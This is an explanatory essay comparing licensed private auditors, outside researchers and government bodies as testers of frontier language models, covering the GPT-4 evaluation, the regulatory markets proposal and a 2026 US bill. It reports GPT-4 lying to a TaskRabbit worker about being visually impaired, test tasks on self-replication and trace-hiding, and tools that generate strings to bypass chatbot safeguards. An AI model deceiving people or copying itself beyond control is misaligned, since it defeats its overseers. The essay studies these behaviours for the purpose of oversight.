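# Private licensed auditors or government evaluators: who should test frontier language models

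## What was in dispute, and the terms it needs

Frontier language models are the most capable general-purpose language models of their time. A few companies build them, and outsiders learn little about what a new model can do unless the company tells them or lets them test it. Since 2022, researchers, AI companies and governments have disagreed about who should test these models: private auditors with a state licence, academic and civil-society researchers, or government testing bodies.

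In early 2023 no law specified who should test frontier language models. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) described the AI governance of the previous decade as mostly "soft law", meaning principles and voluntary codes that governments cannot directly enforce. The European Union's AI Act was still a proposal, and it would have let most providers of high-risk systems certify their own compliance. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022), a field survey of people who audit algorithms, cited a 2021 New York City law that required outside audits of AI hiring tools, but no such law covered language models.

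### The test of GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) describes giving early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, is now a separate organisation called METR. ARC looked in particular for one dangerous ability, that of a model to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles in the real world. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) later named this ability "autonomous replication and adaptation".

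A language model by itself only produces text, so ARC put GPT-4 inside a simple program loop that let it run code, reason step by step in writing, and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC tested whether this program, running on a cloud server with a small amount of money and an account with a language model service, could make more money, set up copies of itself and become more robust. The tasks included running a phishing attack against a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, and hiding its traces on the current one. In another task, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it was a person with a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the solution.

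ARC found the versions of GPT-4 it tested ineffective at replicating on their own. But it had access only to early versions, and it could not fine-tune them, that is, train them further on the tasks in question. The version OpenAI released had a longer context length and was in some cases better at solving problems. ARC's access was close to what *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls black-box access, where testers send a model inputs and read its outputs without seeing its internal workings. OpenAI itself wrote that a reliable judgement about the released GPT-4 would require ARC to test the final model and do its own fine-tuning.

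The terms of METR's work on GPT-4 were also weak. METR later explained that a non-disclosure agreement covered all of the work, that its team had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the company what it found, and that nobody formally expected the findings to inform the release decision. METR asked people not to describe GPT-4 as "audited".

### Evaluation, audit and party

Brundage and colleagues, who propose a system of private audits for AI companies, use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation behind it. Product certifiers use the word more narrowly. ERA's *Evaluation*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency, limits it to choosing what to examine and determining the facts, so an evaluation does not include a verdict.

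An audit goes further than an evaluation. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard on the vocabulary of testing and certification, defines an audit as a process of obtaining information about something and determining objectively how far it fulfils specified requirements. Somebody has to define those requirements before the audit begins. "GPT-4 failed to copy itself to a new server" is the result of an evaluation. An audit could conclude that the developer's safeguards meet the standard for models that can copy themselves, but in early 2023 such a standard hardly existed. An audit can also cover things that testing a model cannot reveal, such as the security of the developer's servers or how its managers decide on a release.

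Brundage and colleagues define "frontier" models as general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. They chose capability over computing power or money spent because capability bears more directly on risk. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but has long since stopped being one, because the definition depends on the best systems at the time.

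Writers on auditing divide testers into first, second and third parties, but they define the second and third differently. All agree that a developer testing its own model is a first party. ISO/IEC defines a second party as someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a purchaser, and a third party as someone independent of the provider who has no such interest. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) define a second party as a contractual counterparty, or someone the counterparty hires, and a third party as an ostensibly independent body engaged for the audit. Costanza-Chock and co-authors are stricter, treating contractors as second parties and reserving "third party" for those with no contractual relationship to the audit's target.

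The strict version is simple, but it would exclude an accountant who audits a company's books under a legal duty, because the company signs a contract and pays the fee. ISO/IEC warns against relying on the labels in a contract and looks at who has control instead. That test suits language models better, because almost any serious access to them comes with some kind of agreement. A third party is therefore a tester that is neither the developer nor a contractor working on the developer's behalf. A fee from the developer is a reason to ask who controls the work, but it does not by itself settle whether the tester is a third party.

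### The jobs inside an audit

"Who should test?" sounds like one question, but an audit contains several jobs, and different people can do them. ISO/IEC divides the process into selection, determination, review, decision, attestation (issuing a statement of the result) and surveillance (repeating the work so that the statement stays valid). For frontier models it is enough to separate four:

- designing the test, which includes choosing the abilities to look for and the result that would count as a failure;
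- gathering the evidence, by running the test, reading internal records or interviewing staff;
- judging the evidence against the standard;
- acting on the judgement, for instance by delaying a release, ordering a repair or imposing a fine.

In the GPT-4 case, ARC ran the test and drew a conclusion about replication. OpenAI decided which versions ARC could use and when, published the result, and alone decided whether to release the model. The work can be divided in other ways. METR says its main aim is to build evaluation methods that a government, a developer's own staff or another outside group could use, so it can design the methods and leave the rest to others. Anthropic wrote its own report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, and METR published a review of that report in March 2026. METR, a private non-profit, also lends its expertise to public bodies by partnering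 with the UK's AI Security Institute and giving technical help to the European AI Office.

The division matters because most arguments in the dispute apply to only some of the jobs. If government agencies cannot hire enough engineers, that is a reason against having them design tests and collect evidence, but it has little bearing on who should have the power to stop a release. Hadfield and Clark point out that many regulatory choices about AI are value judgments, such as how much risk to accept for how much benefit. Technical skill gives a private tester no special authority over those choices, so the point applies mainly to who sets the standard.

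A developer can also control a test without doing any of the jobs itself. In *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) list the decisions a developer must partly give up for outside scrutiny to be independent: who selects and pays the testers, which questions and methods they may use, what access they get, and what happens to the results. They argue that whoever controls access can in effect veto the whole exercise. By that measure, OpenAI kept nearly all the control in 2023.

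### Licences and accreditation

People who called for "licensing" in 2023 wanted different things. A licence for the auditor is the state's permission to audit developers, which the state can withdraw. Hadfield and Clark proposed a version of this. A licence for the developer is the state's permission to train or release a model, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recommended to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023. A state could license auditors but let anyone build a model, or license developers but do all the testing with its own staff.

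ISO/IEC defines accreditation as a third party's formal statement that a testing body is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. An accreditor's authority may come from government, contracts or market acceptance. Accreditation gives customers evidence that a tester is competent, but does not by itself permit the tester to do anything. Costanza-Chock and co-authors recommended a formal system for evaluating algorithmic auditors, possibly including accreditation. Anderljung and colleagues suggested accrediting or vetting outside testers as a condition of access to models.

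In practice, the line between accreditation and a licence is less firm. European Union governments appoint the national accreditation bodies, and for some products, including toys and lifts, the law requires the bodies that check them to be accredited, according to LASA's *About Accreditation*, a Lithuanian government page. A testing firm that loses its accreditation in those fields can no longer do that work, much as if it had lost a licence. The two still differ in their criteria. An accreditor assesses whether the tester is competent and impartial, whereas under Hadfield and Clark's scheme the government would assess whether the private regulator's methods achieve the outcomes the government has set, which is harder to show.

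### The answers of 2022 and 2023

Hadfield, of the University of Toronto and OpenAI, and Clark, of Anthropic, argued for licensed private regulators. In their "regulatory market", the government would set the required outcomes and make companies buy oversight from competing private firms that it licenses.

Raji and colleagues, at Berkeley and Stanford, argued for an audit system in which outside researchers, journalists and civil-society groups can participate effectively. Such outsiders had exposed many of the worst failures of earlier algorithms, but policy proposals at the time relied on audits that companies would commission, pay for and control.

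The British government, and then the US government, chose public bodies that test models with their own technical staff. Britain began with a Frontier AI Taskforce and £100 million, and wanted neutral third parties to assess the risks.

The camps overlapped. Anderljung and colleagues wanted government agencies, academics, non-profits and private companies all to take part in what they called "external scrutiny", and Hadfield and Clark said that regulatory markets would not suit every circumstance. The main events came quickly:

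- **June 2022:** Raji and colleagues publish their proposal for outside oversight.
- **August 2022:** OpenAI begins recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4.
- **March 2023:** OpenAI releases GPT-4 with an account of ARC's test.
- **April 2023:** Hadfield and Clark publish *Regulatory Markets*, and Britain announces its taskforce.
- **May 2023:** Altman calls for licences for developers at the Senate hearing.
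- **June 2023:** The European Parliament adopts a text of the AI Act that would require "independent experts" to take part in designing and testing foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products build.
- **July to September 2023:** Fifteen companies sign voluntary commitments at the White House, which include outside attempts to make their models misbehave ("red-teaming").
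- **November 2023:** Britain and the United States announce AI safety institutes.

### Hard cases

The definitions earn their keep only if they sort the arrangements that people actually argue about.

| Tester | Third party? | Independent of the developer? | Licensed? | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy that the developer hires and controls | No | No | No | No |
| Experts whom the developer pays to attack its model | No | No, though they may be impartial | No | No |
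| ARC Evals, testing GPT-4 | Yes, narrowly | In its finances from this work, but not in access or publication | No | No |
| Government agency under a voluntary agreement | Yes | In staff and budget, but not in access | No, and it needs no licence | Yes |

Disputes over hired auditors predate those over language models. pymetrics, a company that sells software for screening job candidates, contracted outside researchers to examine its code and marketed the result as a third-party audit. Many members of the research community where the study appeared objected in an open letter, because the company had funded the work and several of its employees were co-authors. HireVue, another screening company, hired the consultancy ORCAA and was then criticized for misrepresenting the findings and placing the report behind a non-disclosure agreement. Costanza-Chock and co-authors, who recount both disputes,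 class the two audits as second-party. ISO/IEC would call a consultant's work first-party wherever the client controls it. Yet Raji and colleagues cite as a third-party audit Business for Social Responsibility's assessment of Facebook's entry into Myanmar, although Facebook itself engaged the non-profit. Because a hired auditor's work can be called first-, second- or third-party, a reader learns very little from seeing "third-party audit" on a developer's website. The reader also needs to know whether the client could narrow the questions or withhold the report. If a law settled both matters and licensed the auditor, the same firm, paid the same fee, could count as a third party.

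OpenAI engaged more than 50 experts, in fields from chemistry to law, to attack GPT-4. It chose both the fields and the people, and it contracted specialists to test the model's use in cyberattacks. The company acknowledged that its choices introduced biases, since most of the experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries and its way of recruiting them favoured the risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind. ISO/IEC distinguishes impartiality (objectivity about the outcome) from independence (freedom from another's control), and a chemist under contract can be impartial without being independent. Expert attacks can reveal a great deal, but the developer decides what to do with the findings.

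ARC is a borderline case of a third party. OpenAI described ARC's access as part of the same expert red-teaming, but METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that the organisation takes no payment for its risk assessments, which go back to GPT-4, though companies have given it access to their models and free tokens to use them. ARC was not an ordinary contractor for OpenAI, because it was testing a risk that it had its own reasons to study. It was therefore a third party, but it could see only what OpenAI showed it and had no right to publish.

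Both Raji and colleagues and Costanza-Chock and co-authors count public agencies as third parties, and an agency that tests models under a voluntary agreement seems the clearest example. ISO/IEC instead lists regulators that protect consumers and the public among the second parties, because they act for the users. This disagreement matters less than the fact that the agreement is voluntary. The agency's staff answer to the state, and the developer does not pay their wages. Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American institutes tested models before release and found safety problems that developers then fixed, so voluntary testing can work. But the developer can still refuse to hand over a model, or hand it over late, and an agency with no legal power to demand one is in that respect no better placed than ARC was.

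## The proposal for licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have published their scheme for licensed private regulators three times. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) first appeared as a preprint in December 2019, when Clark worked at OpenAI. By April 2023, when the second version appeared, Clark had co-founded Anthropic and Hadfield was a senior policy adviser to OpenAI. Both therefore held posts at the kind of company their scheme would oversee, and they disclosed this. The law journal *Jurimetrics* published the revised version in winter 2026, by which time Hadfield had moved from Toronto to Johns Hopkins University.

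The mechanism has barely changed since 2019, but the argument for it and the examples have. The 2019 paper stressed the speed and global reach of AI. Its worked example was commercial drones, whose image-recognition software an attacker can fool with tiny changes to what the camera sees. It also examined four existing mixtures of public and private regulation, and presented two as failures (credit rating agencies before 2008 and Boeing's 737 MAX) and two as promising. The 2023 version dropped the drone example and the promising cases, and built the argument around a technical and a democratic "deficit" in existing AI governance.

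The 2026 version keeps that argument and adds a section on China and the first detailed example about frontier models, on biological weapons. It is also more open about how much the scheme would require of governments. By then the idea had some outside support. Hadfield and Clark cite a 2024 essay in which Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, argued for a market of AI testing companies, and American legislators had begun to draft bills that would license private verifiers.

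### How the market would work

The government begins by setting outcomes, but does not prescribe how to achieve them. An outcome can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as the traceability of bank transactions. In the biological weapons example, the outcome is high confidence that a model would not make terrorists and other non-state groups better at producing dangerous toxins, even after state-of-the-art attacks on its safeguards.

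Private regulators, which can be companies or non-profits, then apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve the outcome. The government licenses several in each field so that they compete. For biological weapons, it would announce when it expected to issue licences, and an expert group would assess the applicants. The group would decide what counts as "high confidence" or "state-of-the-art", review the licensees frequently at first, and add more specific criteria as knowledge improved.

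From a set date, every developer of a frontier model, open or closed, would need a paid contract with one of the licensed regulators. The developer could choose its regulator and switch later. To keep the cost of switching low, Clark and Hadfield suggested that the government make regulators transfer a client's test sets and results to its new regulator. They also suggested a cap on any one regulator's share of the market.

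The private regulator writes rules for its clients, monitors whether they comply and can fine them. Its powers come partly from its contract with each client and partly from the government. It may also build its own technology. A regulator of self-driving cars, for instance, might collect data from the vehicles, use machine learning to spot behaviour that raises the risk of accidents, and modify the cars' algorithms. The regulator's role is much broader than an auditor's, because it also writes the detailed standard and acts on its own judgement.

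In the biological weapons example, the licensees look more like ordinary testers. Hadfield and Clark explain how a red-teaming company would get and keep its licence, but they say little about what it could do to a developer whose model failed.

Lastly, the government checks the results. It might compare the accident rates of cars under different regulators, audit random samples of bank transactions, or stage attacks on drones to test a regulator's procedures. If a regulator does badly, the government can attach conditions to its licence, suspend it or revoke it.

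A private regulator could hold licences from several governments, each of which sets the outcomes it requires. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven regulators of facial recognition software. Three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the software in use, and one convenes jury-like panels to judge whether the software treats groups fairly. Each country licenses the regulators whose methods it trusts. A software company could then operate in several countries by satisfying one regulator, and the countries would not have to agree on a technical standard. Hadfield and Clark think this matters most for the United States and China, which are unlikely to agree on one.

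### The argument and its weak points

Supporters of the scheme argue that public agencies lack the technical skill to regulate AI and cannot easily hire people who have it, while industry standards bodies have the skill but no democratic authority. They expect competition between private regulators to draw money and engineers into better oversight tools. They also argue that the government can measure outcomes and so hold every regulator to the same level of protection, leaving the regulators to compete on cost rather than strictness.

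Clark and Hadfield compared research budgets to show how far public agencies lag behind. In 2017, Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.5 billion on research and development, while the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in total. The figures show that companies can outbid governments for engineers, though they don't directly measure spending on regulation. Clark and Hadfield add that even a government that hired top engineers would give them too little incentive and support to invent new tools.

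The government would still have to judge the private regulators. An agency that cannot tell whether a model would help someone make a weapon will also struggle to judge a testing company's assurance that it would not. The 2026 version concedes that overseeing private regulators would require more technical experts inside government, and that the scheme might make them easier to recruit but would not remove the difficulty. It replies that the government would oversee perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 AI companies, and would learn from the data and expertise of all those regulators. That argument is good for banks or drone manufacturers but weak for frontier language models, because five or ten regulators could easily outnumber the developers.

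Governments in Europe, the United States and Britain have looked to standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for the technical detail that their laws and guidelines lack. Hadfield and Clark object to this reliance. Most of the engineers on ISO's committees work for companies that will adopt the standards. ISO also sells its standards, and Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for the fourteen on AI that existed in summer 2022. They object to ISO publishing statistical measures of bias, because elsewhere in the economy legislators, judges and juries decide what counts as discrimination. They accept private standards for screw threads and steam boilers, where everyone agrees on the aim, such as preventing boiler explosions.

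Voters do not choose private regulators either, and given a vague outcome, a private regulator would have to make the same value judgements that a standards committee makes now. If the law requires a "reasonably low" number of accidents, whoever turns that phrase into a rule decides how many accidents are acceptable. The proposal's answer is that the government sets the outcomes and can withdraw the licence, which works to the extent that the outcomes are specific.

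Biological weapons are an odd test of this premise, since hardly anyone disputes the goal. People will dispute how many legitimate questions about biology a model should refuse in order to make misuse a little less likely. In the example, the government's expert group would have to settle this when it interprets "high confidence". The choice would at least stay with a public body, though an unelected one.

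Clark and Hadfield hope that competition will come from engineers who leave AI companies to found businesses that sell oversight, and from investors who back several approaches at once. In 2019 they suggested that OpenAI's safety and policy team could become such a business. The closest thing to a trial of the idea is the regulation of lawyers in England and Wales. Under the Legal Services Act of 2007, a public board approves the bodies that regulate lawyers, and there were nine when Clark and Hadfield wrote. New kinds of legal business won about a third of the market within three to six years, but the regulators went on regulating much as before. Each was responsible for a particular profession, and a solicitor could not switch regulators without qualifying for a different profession.

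The paper attributes this to the design of the British scheme, which took over the old professional bodies without setting out to make them compete. It suggests that a better design could have dealt with the cost of switching fairly easily. That may be true, but the paper's closest precedent still does not show competition between regulators producing better oversight.

Clark and Hadfield's other hopeful case was a programme for medical devices. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept a single audit by a private auditor whom the manufacturer pays, and public officials check the auditors' work. Participation grew from 222 manufacturers in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018, with 14 auditing organisations. So companies will readily use authorised auditors, at least when one audit replaces several. But Clark and Hadfield said it was too early to judge how well the programme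 worked. And because the governments set the standards, which can be highly prescriptive, the programme is better evidence for licensed auditing than for private regulators that devise their own methods.

The premise that governments can measure outcomes is plausible for cars and banks. Accidents and fraudulent transactions are common enough to count, so a government will eventually notice a regulator whose clients do worse than others. A biological attack aided by a language model may never happen, whether the regulator is good or bad, and any licence that concerns rare disasters has the same problem. Hadfield and Clark respond with the expert group, which would start from a general principle, examine each licensee's technology and performance, and develop measures over time. This seems sensible, but the government would then be judging the regulators' methods more than their results, which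 takes the technical skill that agencies supposedly lack.

The last step, that regulators will compete on cost and not on strictness, depends on all of this. The developer chooses and pays the regulator, and an easy way to please a developer is to ask less of it. Clark and Hadfield warned that without strong oversight private regulators might compete only by lowering their standards, as credit rating agencies had done. Their safeguard is the licence. A regulator that misses the required outcome can lose its whole business, and its rivals have a reason to expose it. So competition will not weaken standards only where the government can detect the decline. It can probably do this with crash statistics, but it will find it much harder with tests for dangerous abilities, because a weak test and a safe model both produce a clean report.

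### From cars and drones to language models

Apart from the biological weapons example, the papers mostly discuss self-driving cars, banks, drones and facial recognition. In these fields, a regulator knows what the AI is for and can have many clients, and failures often leave a record. Frontier language models have no single purpose, and only a few companies build them.

Some of the scheme still applies. A government could set an outcome for one risk at a time, license specialised testers for it, and require developers to use them. Hadfield and Clark chose red-teaming because developers already want it. Anthropic, for instance, hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific in 2023 to study whether its systems could speed up work on biological weapons. Hadfield and Clark expect that a licensing scheme would bring non-profit testers much larger donations, or lead them to become companies and raise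 capital. Testers could also use some tools for more than one client. Researchers have already trained models to write strings of apparently meaningless characters that get past a chatbot's safeguards, and a testing company could improve such a tool and use it on every developer's models.

The proposal's reliance on competition between regulators applies less well to frontier models. According to the proposal, a market of regulators would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies developed a given kind of AI, because each regulator needs several clients and must be at risk of losing them. The proposal also predicts that a global market would support more regulators. That helps in industries where each country has its own companies, such as banking or drone operation, but frontier developers already sell their models worldwide, so adding countries would add few clients.

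Hadfield and Clark acknowledge other limits, and they present the scheme as an addition to other forms of AI governance. Private regulators could collude with each other or help their clients cheat. Developers' fees would cover part of the cost of regulation, but the government would still have to fund its own oversight, and they cite Boeing as a case where it did not fund enough. They say the scheme cannot make an unwilling government regulate, for instance one that fears losing a lead in AI. After a serious accident, legislators might dictate the details themselves, and developers who expected this would have less reason to cooperate with a private regulator. More organisations and unfamiliar procedures would also make the system harder to follow and perhaps easier to exploit.

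Openly released models pose a separate problem because anyone can run them, including people no regulator can reach. The proposal would also be difficult to start. Governments would need new licensing systems, legislators would have to agree on a legal framework, and investors would have to fund regulators that hardly exist yet.

### A model of the regulators' incentives

A government could use rewards, as well as the threat of losing a licence, to make private regulators do their job. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to compare two kinds of reward in a model with 50 regulators and 50 AI companies. A government outside the game sets the regulators' payments and makes every company deal with a regulator.

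Each regulator chooses to be high-quality or low-quality. High quality costs it 1 unit of profit. Only a high-quality regulator can catch an unsafe company, which it does with probability d, set to 0.6 in the main results. The companies observe the regulator's choice before deciding whether to be safe. A company can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when it faces a high-quality regulator.

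The companies race in pairs to develop a new AI capability worth B. Safe development takes time W and costs c. An unsafe company is faster, but risks a disaster that costs it the prize, and if the regulator catches it, the regulator slows it to a fraction f of the safe speed. Two safe companies each earn B/2W − c on average. A safe company racing an unsafe one earns

d/(1 + f) × B/W − c,

because it can win only if the regulator catches its rival.

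In the main example, B/W is 100, c is 1, f is 0.5, the risk of disaster is 60%, and unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast. Suppose a company's rival is unsafe. Under a low-quality regulator, the company loses 1 by being safe and earns 30 by being unsafe. Under a high-quality regulator, it earns 39 by being safe and at most about 25 by being unsafe. A high-quality regulator therefore makes safety the better choice, provided that some regulator has enough incentive to be high-quality.

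Bova and colleagues call their two schemes "bounty" and "vigilant" incentives. Under the bounty scheme, the government pays a regulator only when it catches unsafe behaviour. Under the vigilant scheme, the government pays it anyway but takes the money back if it missed unsafe behaviour that it should have caught. With a payment of 1.2, their formulas give a regulator these net profits:

| How the companies behave | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
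|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

With bounties, a regulator always earns more by choosing low quality. A larger bounty could make it profitable to catch companies that are always unsafe, but it would not help with companies that behave well only when a high-quality regulator is watching. A high-quality regulator catches nothing at these companies, so it earns no bounty and stops investing in quality, and the companies become unsafe again. The vigilant scheme makes high quality worthwhile when companies behave this way, as long as the payment is larger than the extra cost of high quality, which is 1.

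In the model, regulators and companies gradually copy their more successful peers, and the paper calculates how often each combination occurs in the long run. With bounties, no regulator invests in quality, and companies behave as they would without the market. With vigilant payments, many regulators invest and unsafe behaviour falls, though not to zero. If companies become safe whatever the regulator does, a low-quality regulator earns 1.2 and a high-quality one 0.2, so some regulators lower their standards.

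This result supports the part of Hadfield and Clark's scheme that punishes regulators for missing failures, because a threat to revoke a licence works much like a threat to take back a payment. But the government would also have to discover the failures that the regulators missed. Bova and colleagues say that governments would need to know the latest AI systems well and monitor the companies independently, so the market would complement public monitoring but could not replace it.

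In the model, a government that regulated companies directly, and was just as good at catching them, deterred unsafe behaviour more completely than the market did. It scored worse on overall welfare, however, because it kept punishing companies in cases where faster, riskier development was better for society by the model's measure. Private regulators tend to stop investing in those cases.

That is a fairly weak argument against public regulators of frontier models, because the basic model measures society's welfare as the sum of the companies' payoffs and ignores harm to anyone else. When the paper adds large harms to outsiders, overregulation stops being an important concern, which removes much of the market's advantage. The paper's one illustration about language models, which used GPT-3 and similar systems, also gives little support to a regulatory market. With a risk of disaster around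 50% and unsafe development about four times as fast, the paper expects such a market to bring mainly overregulation. Those numbers are purely illustrative, and the basic model's narrow view of welfare affects this result too.

More important for Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the model matches companies with regulators instead of letting companies choose, so it cannot show whether regulators would compete on cost or on leniency. Bova and colleagues also leave capture out of the model, though they suggest that a company would find it harder to collude with many private regulators than with a single public one. They expect that if the market set the fees, AI companies would probably pay more to regulators they expected to evaluate them favourably.

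## What a licence for auditors can and cannot guarantee

A licence means that the state has checked an auditor's competence, its independence from the companies it audits, its methods, or its results, meaning how safe its clients' models prove to be. Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market relies mainly on results. Officials can check the other three more easily in advance, but a competent and independent auditor with good methods can still miss a dangerous model.

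The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US Congress, shows how legislators would write such a licence. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026 with four other members from both parties. According to LegiScan's record of the bill, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the House referred it to two committees that day and had taken no further action by early September. In December it is still a bill, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

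### Three tiers of developer and two kinds of audit

The bill covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its duties increase with the company's size over the previous three years:

- Every frontier developer publishes a report on each new model, including the results of its risk assessments. It also reports any "critical safety incident" to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Examples are the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves) and a loss of control over the model.
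- A large frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must also publish a "frontier AI framework", which explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and hire a third party each year to audit whether it has followed that framework.
- A very large frontier developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development. It must also retain a licensed verifier, or independent verification organization (IVO).

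The bill defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in property damage. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by helping to make a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

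The bill's top tier is deliberately small. Scott Franklin of Florida, one of the sponsors, said that the bill focuses on a "handful of companies", as Ripon Advance reported in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would let the Commerce Department raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models would fall outside the scheme until Congress changed the law.

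Unlike the licensed verification, the annual audit checks whether a developer kept to its own framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily. The bill limits this problem by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks. The annual auditor does not need a licence; the only requirements are "demonstrated competence" and no financial interest in the developer.

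The licensed verifier judges whether the framework and the developer's management, risk monitoring and response to the risks it finds are good enough. The test is whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. That is largely a value judgement. Suppose two verifiers agree that a model will speed up medical research and that it adds a one-in-10,000 chance each year of a man-made epidemic. They could still disagree about whether the benefit justifies the risk, and more testing would not settle the disagreement. Hadfield and Clark wanted governments to make such choices. Under the bill, a private body would make them first, unless the department wrote much more detailed rules on how to weigh benefits against risks.

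### What the licence would certify

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would issue the licences. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and measures, how it would prescribe and check repairs, how it would keep its methods up to date, and which staff and subcontractors it would use. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate. The bill also lists findings that would require the Under Secretary to revoke a licence.

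| Quality | What the applicant must show | What would cost it the licence |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The technical qualifications of its staff and subcontractors, as part of the plan | Failing to carry out its duties under the bill |
| Independence | That it is independent of the AI industry | A material change that compromises its independence |
| Method | A plan adequate in every element | A misleading plan, a serious failure to follow the plan, or methods that have become obsolete |
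| Results | No past results | Verified models that fall short of acceptable risk mitigation, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer failed to fix it |

At first, the licence would mainly certify independence and method, which is understandable because hardly any organisation has a record of verifying frontier developers. But the bill requires the plan to be adequate "to ensure" that the models the verifier assesses reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. A verifier can look for problems and report them, but it can't ensure that the developer fixes them, so an Under Secretary who read the requirement literally might never license anyone.

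The largest developers would not have to retain a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with room for a client. The bill requires the licensing rules to be written within 180 days of its becoming law, but it sets no deadline for issuing the first licence. If no applicant qualified, the largest developers would face only the annual audit of compliance with their own frameworks. The Under Secretary would therefore be under some pressure to approve the best available applicants, even if they fell short of the standard.

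The bill is more specific about independence. Verifiers would have to disclose their sources of funding and check their own staff and leaders for ties to the industry. But each developer would choose and hire its own verifier, which is hard to reconcile with independence from the industry as a whole. This is the main objection in the Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

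The bill would also have Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, publish a yearly report on the market for verifiers. The office would count the licensed verifiers, assess whether they had enough capacity, and look for threats to their independence. This would be a useful check because the office is outside both the industry and the Commerce Department. But it could only make recommendations, and its first report would be due a year after the bill became law, when few verifiers, if any, would have completed an assessment.

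A licensed verifier would have far more access than ARC had to GPT-4. The developer would have to give it timely access to unredacted records, staff, systems and any other information it reasonably needed, including about models used only inside the company. The developer could impose only narrow security rules, and the verifier would have to describe in its report any serious limit on what it saw. The verifier would report at least every six months, sending each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time so that the developer could not hold back a bad one.

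Access to records doesn't help a verifier much if the developer never made them. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (2026), an article in an accounting trade magazine, Germer argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time of the events. The bill requires developers and verifiers to keep assessment reports and the supporting material for five years, but has no general rule about what a developer must write down when it decides to train or release a model. A verifier who arrives six months later may have to rely on managers' memories. The Under Secretary could close much of this gap by adding such records to the minimum requirements for frameworks.

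### From a bad report to an emergency order

Suppose a verifier finds that a developer's safeguards would not stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon. It sends its report, with recommended fixes, to the developer and the Under Secretary. Within 14 days the developer must tell the verifier what it has done or plans to do in response. The verifier then has a week to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. By day 30 the developer must send the opinion to the Under Secretary with a summary of the findings, and publish a redacted copy of the original report.

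The bill would fine a developer up to $1 million a day for missing these steps, denying access or misrepresenting the facts to the Under Secretary. It has no equivalent fine for a developer that files every document on time but declines to make the repairs. The department's rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might fill the gap, but the bill does not define them. The main improvement sought by Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, is to give the government more ways to push companies to fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

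If the verifier decides that the weakness poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and can take effect before the developer has had a hearing if the danger is too urgent to wait for one. A final order needs written findings and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with new findings. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could bring up to ten years in prison.

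The verifier can refer a dangerous model to the Secretary, but only a public official can order a halt. This division is sensible because such an order could cost a company billions of dollars, and courts can review what the Secretary does. However, even the best verifier could not guarantee a response, because the Secretary has no duty to issue an order after a referral. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but can ignore the advice. The emergency order would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on these grounds.

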